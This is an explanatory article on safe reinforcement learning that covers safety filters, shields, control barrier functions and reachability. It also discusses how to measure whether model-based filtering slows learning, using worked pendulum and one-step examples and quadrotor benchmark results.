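# Does safe exploration with a model of the dynamics slow reinforcement learning, and how is the cost measured?

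## What does a safe-exploration method do with a model of the dynamics?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes the state of a system (such as the tilt of a pole or the position and speed of a drone), takes an action, and receives the next state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step. One such exchange is an environment step, and researchers usually measure learning speed by counting these steps. Safe exploration is the study of agents that must not do damage while they are still learning. Many of its methods use a dynamics model, a rule that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. Researchers disagree on whether learning under such protection takes more environment steps or fewer, and understanding why requires knowing how these methods use the model.

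### The learning loop

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Its return is the sum of the rewards that follow, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1 and usually makes later rewards count for less. Training normally runs in episodes, in which the agent acts for a fixed number of steps or until something ends the run, and then starts again. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the algorithm records the state, action, next state and reward at each step and uses these records to improve the policy, typically on the assumption that both the dynamics and the reward function are unknown.

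A reinforcement learning agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, including some that look worse than the best it has found so far. Early in training, most of the actions it tries are bad. A crash in a simulator only requires a reset, but a real crash may destroy the drone. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* for a separate safety mechanism, because data-driven controllers can often offer few formal guarantees.

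### Two meanings of a safety limit

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the agent maximises expected return while keeping expected cumulative cost below a limit. If a delivery robot is allowed to bump into furniture twice per episode on average, an episode with ten bumps is acceptable as long as enough other episodes have none. Some algorithms for this problem penalise cost and adjust the size of the penalty during training. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that such an agent may have to exceed the limit during training to learn to stay within it.

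Other work demands a limit that holds at every step. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, write F for the set of failure states and require

Pr[ sₜ ∉ F for all t ] = 1,

so that no single run may fail, however good the average. Formally this is a CMDP with a budget of exactly zero, as they note, though in practice it leads to quite different methods. Looser versions allow failure with some small probability δ. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, consider a probabilistic limit reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner. They are much more doubtful about self-driving cars, where the events that matter most are rare ones that a statistical assessment can easily miss.

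How much a model matters depends largely on which of these limits the method uses. An agent can estimate an expected cost by averaging over its own episodes, including the bad ones. It cannot learn a zero-failure rule this way, because the rule forbids the failures it would need to learn from. Knowledge of what leads to failure has to come from another source, which for most methods is a dynamics model.

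The method must also avoid states from which failure can no longer be prevented. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, a drone that has hit nothing yet may be flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. Engineers therefore work with the safe set, which contains the states from which some sequence of actions keeps the system within its limits for all future time. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, uses the example of an upright pendulum, a 2 kg mass on a 1 m rod, with a motor at the base that can exert at most 3 newton-metres. The rod may not lean more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) from the vertical or turn faster than 0.6 radians per second. Gravity accelerates a rod at angle θ by 10 sin θ radians per second squared, and the motor can oppose it with at most 1.5. The two balance at about 0.15 radians. A rod at rest at 0.2 radians is within the limits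 but outside the safe set, because it will go on to cross 0.3 whatever the motor does.

### What the designer may know beforehand

The strongest assumption is that the designer has the exact dynamics. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023) make a restricted version of this assumption in *Learn With Imagination*. Their agent can use the true dynamics only during training, and only through a black-box simulator, which returns the next state for any state and action without showing its equations. They assume no model mismatch, meaning that the predicted next state always matches the one that occurs, and leave the more realistic case to later work.

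More commonly the designer has a nominal model, perhaps from textbook mechanics, and a bound on its error. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues write the real system as

xₖ₊₁ = f̄(xₖ, uₖ) + w(xₖ, uₖ), with w always in W.

Here x is the state, u the action, f̄ the nominal model and w the mismatch. W is the uncertainty set, the range of mismatches the method guards against. The guarantee is void if W is too small, while too large a W makes the method guard against events that never happen. Wabersich and colleagues mention cars of a single type, which obey the same equations but differ in their parameters because of manufacturing tolerances and wear. A controller that can handle large differences of this kind is often conservative, meaning that it forbids many actions that would have been safe.

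A method can narrow the gap with data. It records states, actions and rates of change, and fits a correction to the nominal model, often with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an error bar with each prediction. According to Oh and colleagues, methods that learn from data generally still need a coarse model, an initial safe set and a backup controller to begin with, and their guarantees hold with high probability rather than with certainty.

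The designer may also have only a safe baseline policy, such as braking, hovering or standing still, which meets the constraint but may earn little reward. An agent can start from such a policy and return to it. But the baseline alone gives limited help with an unfamiliar action, because braking may be safe from the present state and no longer safe one action later. To find out which actions would make braking unsafe, the agent needs to predict where they lead. Hsu and colleagues show that every safety filter can be described as a fallback policy together with a check that the fallback will still work after the next action. A baseline policy supplies the fallback, but the check still requires some kind of model. Bajelani and van Heusden (2024) observe that the three main approaches to filter design all rely on accurate, explicit models.

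### One step through a filter

A safety filter checks each action the policy proposes before it reaches the system, and replaces any action that would lead out of the safe set. For example, the pendulum might be leaning 0.10 radians to the right and still moving right at 0.10 radians per second when the exploring policy proposes the full 3 newton-metres to the right for the next 0.05 seconds.

The filter first runs the model forward, which predicts that the rod would reach about 0.108 radians and a speed of about 0.23 radians per second, both within the limits. A filter that checked only the next state would allow the action, but this one must also establish that a safe continuation exists from there. For this pendulum at small angles, full torque to the left can still save the rod if and only if θ + 0.32v is at most 0.15, where v is the speed to the right. The predicted state gives 0.18,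 so the filter rejects the proposal. It then searches for the nearest torque that passes the test, about 0.5 newton-metres to the left, and sends that to the motor instead. If the policy had proposed 1 newton-metre to the left, the filter would have passed it on unchanged.

Mismatch between the model and the real system makes the test stricter. Suppose a draught, absent from the model, can exert a torque of up to 0.5 newton-metres on the rod. The filter has to reserve some of the motor's torque to counter it, so the threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.125. The rod's current state scores 0.13, which was inside the safe set before the uncertainty set included the draught. The filter can no longer guarantee safety from that state, even though the draught may never blow.

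The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds conditions that a calculation on paper leaves out. A filter must meet the control deadline, use a fresh estimate of the state, have a feasible correction available, and switch to a fallback when the optimisation fails.

The learning algorithm usually treats the filter as part of the environment, so it records the torque it proposed, 3 to the right, with the next state and reward that the corrected torque produced. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions another controller chose, may store the corrected torque instead. In either case, the learning algorithm need not use a model itself, although the filter does. If it doesn't, the model can speed up or slow down learning only by changing which experiences the agent collects.

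### Four ways to make the check

Finding a safe set is usually easy. As Hsu and colleagues remark, a robot that never moves will not collide with a wall. The hard part is finding a large one. A filter is called permissive if it seldom blocks safe actions and conservative if it blocks many of them. The common designs differ mostly in how they get a large safe set and what inputs they need.

At every step, a model predictive safety filter searches for a short sequence of actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed action, keeps every predicted state within the limits, and brings the system into a terminal set, a small region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. The filter applies the first action and then plans again, so the system may never visit the terminal set. The guarantee works by induction. If a valid plan existed one step ago, its remaining actions,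 plus one more that keeps the system inside the terminal set, form a valid plan now. This assumes that the system went where the model predicted. To allow for mismatch, the filter replaces the predicted path with a tube that contains every state the uncertainty set could produce, and the whole tube must stay within the limits.

Such a filter needs a fast computer, a model it can run forward, a terminal set and, for robustness, an uncertainty set. On the pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues found that it took several orders of magnitude more online computation than the other filters they tried. With a 20-step plan it had the largest safe set in the comparison, but with a 2-step plan it interfered more than any other filter. Model predictive shielding needs less computation because it skips the search for a plan. It simulates the proposed action followed by one fixed fallback policy, such as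 braking, and allows the action if the simulated run ends safely. How permissive it is depends heavily on the quality of the fallback. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three designs of this general type by the set of states in which each filter stays inactive.

A reachability-based filter does most of its work before the agent starts. It treats safety as a game in which the controller tries to avoid failure and a disturbance tries to cause it. For each state x it computes a value V(x), the smallest margin from failure over the whole future when both sides play their best. The calculation runs backwards in time:

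Vₖ(x) = min{ g(x), maxᵤ min_d Vₖ₊₁( f(x, u, d) ) },

where g(x) is the present margin from failure and d is the disturbance, which includes modelling error. The states with a final value of zero or more make up the largest safe set there is. During training the filter passes any action whose worst-case next state still has a value of zero or more, and otherwise switches to the action that maximises V. No filter can guarantee safety against the same disturbances and block less.

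This method requires a model that holds across the whole state space, a bound on the disturbance, and a table that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The pendulum has two state variables, and Wabersich and colleagues filled a grid of 101 by 201 points in about a minute on a laptop. Hsu and colleagues give a practical limit of six continuous variables. A neural network can approximate V for larger systems, but the guarantee then no longer holds unless the filter makes a further check.

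With a control barrier function, a formula takes the place of the table. The designer supplies a function h(x) that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge, and the filter requires at each instant that

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the filter acts like a brake that tightens as the system nears the boundary. In many mechanical systems the action enters the equations linearly, and the closest permitted action is then the solution of a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve fast enough for a walking robot or a racing drone. The filter needs the model's rates of change at the current state and no simulation of the future.

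This filter needs h, and there is no general recipe for finding one, especially when the motors have limited strength. The hand-made function that Wabersich and colleagues used on the pendulum gave a notably smaller safe set than reachability did. The braking condition can also change an action that would have kept the system inside the set. Sun and colleagues use a similar filter, with an energy function called a safety index. Their filter tests candidate actions on the black-box simulator, so it doesn't need equations.

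A shield uses a finite model of the environment. The designer groups the states into a limited number of abstract situations and lists which situations may follow which under each action. The designer also writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the lift never moves while its doors are open". Because the list is finite, an algorithm can find the safe situations by elimination. It removes the situations that break the requirement, then those from which every action might lead to a removed situation, and repeats the second step until nothing changes. The shield permits an action if every situation that might follow it is still on the list.

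*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that automatically constructs shields from a specification and an abstraction, without using details of how the learner works internally. The abstraction serves as the model. It can be far cruder than a set of equations, but it must include every relevant transition that the real system can make, or the guarantee fails. The paper argues that designers need some such abstraction when the permitted actions depend on the state, because they could not otherwise determine which actions to permit. Oh and colleagues reserve "shield" for these finite constructions and "safety filter" for methods that work on the original, often continuous, states, but other authors use the two terms more or less interchangeably.

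### Two opposed expectations

One reason to expect a filter to save samples is that an agent without one spends part of its training in crashes and in states from which a crash is inevitable, and what it learns there is of little use to a policy that avoids them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues expect faster convergence for this reason. They also use the filter to choose starting states. If it can't find a safe plan from a randomly drawn state, they discard that state and draw another, so no episode begins where a crash is already inevitable.

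The opposite expectation, that hard limits during training interfere with learning and lower the performance the agent can finally reach, is at least as common. Oh and colleagues cite several papers for this view but dispute it for a perfect filter, one that blocks only actions that leave the largest safe set. A filter could interfere in several ways. When it blocks an action, the agent never finds out what that action would have earned. If it turns many different proposals into the same correction, the agent sees the same result for all of them and has little basis for preferring one to another. A policy may also keep proposing actions that cross the safety boundary while the filter keeps correcting them, and the resulting oscillation, called chattering, wastes steps. And if the filter is conservative, the most rewarding behaviour may lie in a region the agent cannot enter.

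Sun and colleagues raise the further problem that an agent always protected by a filter may never learn to avoid danger by itself. This does no harm when the filter stays in place after training, as it does for Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, but it matters to Sun and colleagues, who remove the filter and want the policy to remain safe. Whether the same agent counts as a fast learner could therefore depend on whether it is tested with the filter.

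## How is a slowdown measured, and how is safety told apart from model error?

A learning curve plots an agent's return against the number of environment steps it has taken. Anyone who claims that a safety filter slows learning is comparing two such curves, and if the curves cross, they can support either conclusion. As an invented example, suppose one agent trains with a filter and another without on a task where the best possible return is 100, and the experimenter measures both agents' returns every 10,000 steps.

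| Steps (thousands) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Filtered agent | 40 | 64 | 75 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The filtered agent starts well and then stops at 80, because the filter blocks the actions that would earn more.

### Reading speed off the curve

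The simplest measure is the number of steps an agent needs to reach a fixed return. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples needed to reach a given score. It uses this measure instead of comparing scores after a fixed number of samples because needing twice as many samples clearly means half the efficiency, while it is unclear whether twice the score is twice as good.

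Whether a safety filter seems to slow learning depends on the performance threshold the experimenter chooses. With a threshold of 60, the filtered agent reaches it after 20,000 steps and the unprotected one after 60,000, so the filter seems to make learning three times faster. With a threshold of 90, the filtered agent never reaches it. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar example in which changing the threshold reverses the ranking of two algorithms. It concludes that for an algorithm without a proof of convergence to the optimum, a sample count is meaningful only relative to a stated threshold.

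An agent can also cross the performance threshold by luck. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests requiring several consecutive results above the threshold, for example three, and separately counting how often the agent falls below it again. For safe learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes safety in the threshold. In its example, an agent must have a service-quality score above 0.85 while its violation rate is below 0.01, so an agent that earns a high return by breaking the safety limit does not pass.

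Some papers instead measure the steps an agent takes to reach a fraction of its own final return, often 80%. This favours agents that stop improving early. For example, an agent whose filter only let it stand still would reach 80% of its final return immediately. In the table, 80% of the final return is 64 for the filtered agent and 80 for the unprotected one, so the filtered agent is 3.5 times faster by this measure. At a common return of 80, it is only 1.75 times faster.

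The two measures can also differ because an agent learns quickly at the start. In their quadrotor study, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that the filtered agent was ten times faster to reach 80% of its own final return and 2.5 times faster to reach a return of 200. That agent also finished with a higher return, so the tenfold figure reflects its fast start rather than a low target.

Area under the learning curve avoids the choice of a threshold by averaging over the whole run. With measurements m₁, …, m_K at steps t₁, …, t_K, the area is

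AUC = Σₖ ½ (mₖ + mₖ₊₁)(tₖ₊₁ − tₖ).

When measurements are equally spaced, researchers often take the mean of the scaled returns, as *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does. By this measure, the filtered agent scores 0.74 and the unprotected agent 0.57. If training continues to 300,000 steps and both curves stay flat, the filtered agent scores 0.78 and the unprotected agent 0.86, which reverses their ranking. The mean also doesn't show the shape of the curve, since a steady climb can have the same mean as an early peak followed by a collapse.

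The measured slowdown also depends on how returns are scaled. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets zero at the return of a random policy and one at the highest return that any of the compared algorithms achieved. These scores can't be compared across studies, because adding a stronger algorithm lowers the scores of the others. Any return worse than random also counts as zero, so an agent whose early crashes push its return below the random policy's gets the same score as one that only matches the random policy.

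### Regret and sample complexity

Theoretical work mostly uses two other measures. Regret is the total reward lost during learning relative to a stated comparison policy. If that policy earns J per step on average and the learner earns rₜ at step t, then

Regret(T) = T·J − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

Regret is roughly the area between the learning curve and a horizontal line at the comparison policy's return, but it is calculated from the reward earned while exploring, not the return in a separate test.

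The measured shortfall depends heavily on the height of that line. If each column of the table is taken as the average over the preceding 10,000 steps, the filtered agent's total shortfall from the unconstrained best of 100 is 261 by the end, and the unprotected agent's is 435. However, the unprotected agent's total has stopped growing, while the filtered agent's grows by 20 with each further column and will overtake it before step 190,000. Any learner that obeys a limit that lowers the best achievable performance will keep adding to its shortfall in this way, however well it learns. Most theorems therefore compare a safe learner with a safe policy.

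Measuring a slowdown requires choosing a standard of comparison. Schiffer and Janson (2025), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system with one state variable, whose next state is ax + bu plus random noise, with a and b unknown. Earlier work on this problem used the best safe linear controller, u = −Kx with one fixed K, as its standard. Such a controller must react equally strongly to deviations on both sides, even if the limit is much closer on one of them. Under Schiffer and Janson's definition of safety, which constrains the expected next state, only one value of K is safe when the noise has no upper bound.

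Schiffer and Janson measure regret against truncated linear controllers. These apply −Kx unless the expected next state would cross the limit, in which case they apply the action that puts it exactly on the limit. Each is in effect a linear controller with a perfect safety filter. The class contains every safe linear controller, so an algorithm with low regret against the older standard can still have high regret against this one. Both standards use a comparison policy chosen with knowledge of the true dynamics.

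Sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to return, with high probability, a policy within a stated distance of the best one. It does not count losses during learning, so a learner that crashed in every episode could still have a low sample complexity if it needed few samples to return a good policy. "The best one" may mean the best policy overall or the best safe policy, and a bound for one does not automatically give a bound for the other.

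### Computing time and violations

Training with a filter may take longer even if it requires fewer environment steps, because the filter has to solve a problem at every step. In the simulated quadrotor study, each filtered step took about five times as long as an unfiltered one. An agent that needed 2.5 times fewer steps with the filter would have used about twice the computing time of an unfiltered agent, and one that needed ten times fewer would have used about half. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a slower simulator that also ran the drone's internal software, the unfiltered agents completed their steps only 13% faster. On a real drone, the extra computation adds no flight time as long as the filter meets the control deadline, so the number of steps is the better measure there.

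Violations during training are a separate measure, and their total depends on when the experimenter stops counting. Oh and colleagues compared methods on two simulated car tasks, counting each method's violations over the same number of steps, 100,000 for one task and 150,000 for the other. One baseline, the CMDP method Constrained Policy Optimization, converged much later than the rest, so they marked its count at convergence separately. A slower method has more time to accumulate violations before it converges, so a ranking at convergence may differ from one at a fixed number of steps.

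The number of violations also depends on whether the episode continues after the first one. Oh and colleagues ended the unprotected agent's episode at once, so each episode could have at most one violation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let episodes continue, because ending them early kept their unfiltered agents from converging, and reported the share of steps outside the limits. The two measures are not comparable. Neither measures how far the system went past the limit, which for a drone near a wall may matter more than how often it did.

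An agent with zero violations may have a good filter or one that permits almost nothing. To help distinguish these cases, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, also reports the intervention rate. For most of its methods, this is the share of steps at which the safety mechanism changed the agent's action. Lower rates often coincided with higher reward. However, a falling rate can mean either that the filter became more permissive or that the agent learned to stay away from the boundary.

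### Which agents, tested how?

How fast an agent appears to learn may depend on whether the filter is on during the test. In the quadrotor study, final performance also depended on this. With the filter on, the agent trained with it scored 214 and the agent trained without it scored 200. With the filter off, they scored 31 and 222, respectively.

A trained policy can be tested with its safety filter on or off, and both tests are legitimate, but they answer different questions. The test should include the filter if it will stay on in use, and leave it out if the designer intends to remove it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran every evaluation both ways in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* ("run time assurance" is their term for a safety filter). They trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds per configuration, and tested each final policy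 100 times.

The comparison must also be fair to the unprotected agent. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons from the original code, they found three inconsistencies that favoured the safe methods. Some experimenters had let only the safe agents start from an easier range of states. Some had made the unprotected agents learn to recover from situations that no real system recovers from, such as a crash, instead of ending the episode. Others had tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary algorithm at its defaults. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected these inconsistencies, almost all of the improvement credited to the safe methods disappeared. This is a serious reason for caution about older claims that safety speeds up learning, but it does not show that such claims are false in general.

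Good designs separate these factors. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, whose filter also selects safe starting states, trained agents with every combination of filtered actions, penalties for corrections and safe starts, which shows the effect of safe starts alone. The benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* removed one source of difference between three kinds of safety mechanism by giving them the same set of safe states, but they could still differ in how much they restricted the agent. One of them, action masking, lets the agent choose only among actions already known to be safe. For continuous actions, the benchmark's version represents these actions as a box centred in the action space, which can exclude some safe actions.

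### The gap as a sum

A fair comparison can establish that a safe agent earns less at some point in training, but it does not identify the cause. The agent may earn less because the limit forbids the best behaviour, because the filter forbids more than the limit does, or because the agent has not finished learning. Four returns are enough to separate these causes. Let J* be the best return any policy could earn on the real system without a limit, J_safe the best return of any policy that keeps to the limit, J_method the best return that the safety method permits with the model it has, and Jₙ the learner's return after n steps. Then

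J* − Jₙ = (J* − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_method) + (J_method − Jₙ).

The equation is an arithmetic identity, not a theorem about learning. Its middle quantities cancel, so it holds for any four numbers, provided the experimenter measures them all on the real system with the same reward and starting states.

The first bracket is the safety cost. It is never negative, and a better model or algorithm cannot reduce it. The second is the method cost, the return that the method gives up beyond what the limit requires. If the method never changes its model, this cost remains however long the agent trains. The last bracket is the learning gap, the only one that measures slow learning in the strict sense.

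After 30,000 steps in the invented example, the filtered agent's shortfall is 25. If the best safe return is 90, that shortfall consists of a safety cost of 10, a method cost of 10 and a learning gap of 5. The unprotected agent's shortfall is 75, all of it learning gap. At the end of training, the filtered agent has no learning gap left but is still 20 short. The filter has therefore sped up learning but lowered the highest return the agent can reach, and no single measure of speed would show both effects.

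With a perfect filter, the method cost is zero. Oh and colleagues prove that if a policy is within ε of the best return attainable behind such a filter, then the policy and the filter together are within ε of the best safe return. Their theorem also shows that an algorithm's guarantee of eventual convergence still holds behind the filter, but they leave the speed of convergence to future work. The learning gap may therefore shrink faster or more slowly behind a perfect filter than without one.

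Model error can change the learning gap as well as the method cost. An overcautious filter leaves the agent fewer actions to search through, which might close the gap sooner, but it also gives more of the agent's proposals the same correction, which might slow learning. If the learning algorithm plans with the wrong model, its conclusions can be wrong even when its data are correct. In methods that reduce model error during training, J_method rises as the error falls, so some of the agent's apparent learning may come from the filter becoming more permissive.

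### A one-step example

A one-step decision is small enough to calculate in full. The state x is 0.5, and an action u moves it to x + bu, which must not exceed 1. The true value of b is 1, but the designer does not know this. The loss is the squared distance between the next state and 1.2, which lies beyond the limit, and the reward is minus the loss.

Without the limit, the best action is u = 0.7, which moves the state to 1.2 at a loss of 0. With the limit, and with b known, the best action is u = 0.5, which moves the state to exactly 1. The safety cost is the resulting loss of 0.2² = 0.04.

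Now suppose the filter must guard against any b up to 1.25. It has to keep 0.5 + 1.25u at or below 1, so it allows u only up to 0.4. The real system then moves to 0.9, and the loss is 0.3² = 0.09. Of this, 0.04 is the safety cost and 0.05 comes from allowing for model error. A learner that has so far found only u = 0.2 reaches 0.7 and has a loss of 0.25, of which the additional 0.16 is the learning gap.

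The filter might instead use a model in which b = 0.8. Under this model, 0.5 + 0.8u stays within the limit up to u = 0.625. On the real system this action leads to 1.125, which breaks the limit, and the loss falls to about 0.006. The method cost is now negative, about −0.034, so the method appears to outperform the best safe policy because the measure does not count the violation.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of b that a filter might assume in its worst case.

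| Largest b assumed | Largest action allowed | True next state | Loss | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 0.006 | broken |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 1.056 | 0.021 | broken |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.040 | kept |
| 1.1 | 0.455 | 0.955 | 0.060 | kept |
| 1.25 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.090 | kept |
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.833 | 0.134 | kept |

The loss rises steadily from top to bottom, but that column doesn't show where the filter becomes safe. An experimenter who tuned the filter by return alone would pick the top row, so return is misleading unless the number of violations is reported with it.

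The filter in the row for 1.25 loses the extra 0.05 even if the designer's best guess is b = 1, the correct value. The nominal model then has no error, so the loss comes from the width of the uncertainty set. The loss that researchers attribute to model error can come from a wrong guess, an unnecessarily wide safety margin, or both.

A filter can also lose return with a perfect model. Suppose that it knows b = 1 but, like a control barrier function, makes the system slow down near the boundary, so that one step may cover at most 90% of the remaining distance to the limit. The state then stops at 0.95 and the loss is 0.0625. The additional 0.0225 comes from the filter's design. To separate design from model error, the method cost has to be split once more:

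J_safe − J_method = (J_safe − J_true) + (J_true − J_method),

where J_true is the best return that the same method permits when it has the exact dynamics.

### The runs that separate the causes

In a realistic task nobody can calculate these best returns, so experimenters estimate them from long training runs over several seeds. A true-model comparison reruns the safe method with the exact dynamics instead of the nominal model, and with an uncertainty set that covers only the disturbances that really occur. If the experimenter corrects the nominal model but keeps the old margin, the comparison does not measure the effect of the margin. Experimenters need other runs to isolate the effects of the limit and of having a model at all.

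| Runs compared | What differs | What the difference isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained without a model; unconstrained with the nominal model | Access to a model | The model's contribution to learning when there is no limit |
| Unconstrained with the nominal model; safe with the same model | The limit and its enforcement | The effect of safety for this model |
| Safe with the true model; safe with the nominal model | The accuracy of the model | The effect of model error on the safe method |
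| Unconstrained without a model; safe with the nominal model | All of these | The combined effect only |

An unconstrained run on the nominal model and a safe run on the true model differ in both the constraints and the model. Measuring the effect of safety constraints when the model is exact also requires an unconstrained run on the true model. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (Lutter, Hasenclever and Byravan, 2021) compared planning with learned models against planning with the simulator itself, without safety constraints, on five simulated control tasks.

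When only the safety filter uses the model, the unconstrained runs with and without the model are the same run. They differ if the method also plans with the model, and leaving one out can then make an effect of the model look like an effect of safety.

A method may use a dynamics model at more than one point, and each use needs its own test to show where model error does harm. *V-OCBF* (2025) trains a control barrier function from recorded data, then uses a dynamics model at run time to calculate corrections to the agent's actions. On a task with known true dynamics, replacing them with learned dynamics at run time changed safety and reward very little, but using the learned dynamics to train the barrier function noticeably reduced both. The agent did not explore in this experiment, so the result shows how well the filter works, not how fast the agent learns.

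A sweep repeats the safe run at several sizes of mismatch between the model and the real system. It should cover errors in both directions because, as the one-step example suggests, errors in one direction reduce return and errors in the other reduce safety. *Learning When to Act* (2026) tested filters on systems whose mass differed from the mass in the filter's model. A pendulum with 0.7 times the assumed mass swung faster than predicted, and the filter intervened on about 30% of steps, though this varied widely between runs. At 1.3 times the mass, it intervened on about 5%. For a simulated quadrotor with a much wider safety margin, 9 degrees against the pendulum's 1.9, the filter intervened on at most 0.2% of steps under either change in mass.

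The experimenter can create a mismatch between the model and the system by changing either one. Changing the system makes the results harder to interpret because it also changes the task. A heavier pendulum, for example, has its own best safe return. In *Learning When to Act*, a fixed controller that failed at the nominal mass succeeded at 1.3 times that mass, so the change had made the task easier for that controller. A sweep that changes the system therefore needs a new run with the true model at every point.

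The air-hockey experiment in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) raises the same difficulty. The method assumed that the robot's joints accelerate exactly as commanded, while the simulator added mismatch and noise. More noise lowered the return considerably but left safety roughly constant, because the agent settled on a more cautious policy. Some of that loss might be unavoidable, since even a controller with a perfect description of the noise would have to stay further from the limits. The results at different noise levels do not by themselves show how much.

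### safe-control-gym

These runs are much easier in simulation, where the experimenter wrote the true dynamics. Many benchmarks still don't support them because they don't give the agent a model. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) noted that existing safety environments lacked an interface that exposes the designer's prior knowledge of the dynamics. It called for a common benchmark that would, among other things, show how much data each approach needs.

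*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source suite that simulates a pole balanced on a cart and two simplified quadrotors, one that moves only up and down and one that flies in a vertical plane. At the start of each episode, the suite can give the agent the equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form. Separately, the experimenter can change the masses, the pole length or the quadrotor's moment of inertia in the simulated system, add noise to actions and measurements, or apply outside forces such as wind. The experimenter can therefore control exactly how the agent's model differs from the system it acts on.

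Their own demonstration includes part of a true-model comparison. They ran a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller calculated from a linear model, once with the true parameters and once with parameters "overestimated by 150%". They gave the same wrong model to GP-MPC, which plans ahead within the constraints and uses a Gaussian process to correct its model from data. On the cart-pole task, GP-MPC came close to the path of the regulator with the true parameters, which suggests that learning made up for most of the error. But the two are different controllers, and the experiment did not include GP-MPC with the true model, which would have shown how much of the error remained.

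The suite also shows how much a model can contribute on its own. Before any training, GP-MPC performed at a level that two standard model-free algorithms, PPO and SAC, reached only after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It also converged with a tenth of their data or less. Yuan and colleagues attribute this largely to GP-MPC's reasonable prior model. Because GP-MPC respects constraints and plain PPO and SAC do not, the difference in data could be mistaken for an effect of safety. Running GP-MPC on the same model without its constraints would test whether safety contributes to the difference.

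Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues later ran their simulated quadrotor experiments in safe-control-gym with a nominal model they describe as very accurate. Their simulation results are therefore close to those of a safe run with the true model, and provide little evidence of how the filter would affect learning if its model were poor.

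## Do agents trained behind a model-based filter learn faster or slower?

Agents trained behind a model-based filter have usually needed fewer environment steps than unprotected agents, though in some tasks the filter made little or no difference. Most of the evidence is learning curves with no stated speed-up. The quadrotor study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues is more informative than most because it gives step counts and computing times and also tests the trained policies with the filter removed.

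### The quadrotor experiment

The agents had to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small research drone, once around a three-dimensional figure-eight in five seconds. Fifty times a second, an agent received twelve numbers describing the drone's position, angles and their rates of change, and set the thrust of the four rotors. Its reward at each step was

r = exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance in metres between the drone and the point it should have reached. A drone exactly on the path earns 1 per step, or 250 for the whole flight. Half a metre off the path, it earns 0.61 per step.

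The task limited the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation. The permitted range of positions was 5% smaller than the figure-eight, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would break the limit at the outer edges. Staying within the limits therefore reduces the best possible return to below 250.

The filter planned 20 steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds. To measure the error of its nominal model, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues started the simulator in random permitted states, applied random actions, and compared the model's predicted next states with the simulator's. The largest difference between the two state vectors had a length of 0.0205, and the filter guarded against every error up to that size. The researchers trained each configuration of PPO with five random seeds and tested the final policies from 100 starting states. Constrained Policy Optimization did not converge on this task,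 though it had converged late on the car tasks of Oh and colleagues.

Plain PPO needed 2.5 times as many steps to pass a return of 200 as the agents trained with both filtered actions and safe starting states. Plain PPO broke the limits on 82.8% of its training steps, compared with 0.22% for training with filtering, safe starts and a penalty for corrections. Some violations remained because the experimenters had softened the filter's constraints so that it could always find a solution, even if that meant slightly exceeding a limit.

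Plain PPO was not penalized for violating the limits. In a second experiment, the unfiltered agents lost a fixed amount of reward, β, for each violation, and the protected agents lost α times the squared size of each correction. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tried four values each of α and β. The fastest unfiltered agent (β = 0.01) took 1.8 times as many steps to pass 200 as the fastest protected agent (α = 10). This comparison is fairer because both sides had a tuned penalty.

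Both ratios depend on the threshold of 200. Plain PPO finished at an average of 200.2 with the filter on. If the learning curves also come from tests with the filter on, plain PPO stopped improving almost exactly at the threshold, and a small change in its curve could shift the point where it crosses 200 by many steps. The agent with β = 0.01 finished at 208, so the ratio of 1.8 should be less sensitive to such changes.

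### Filtering, penalties and safe starts

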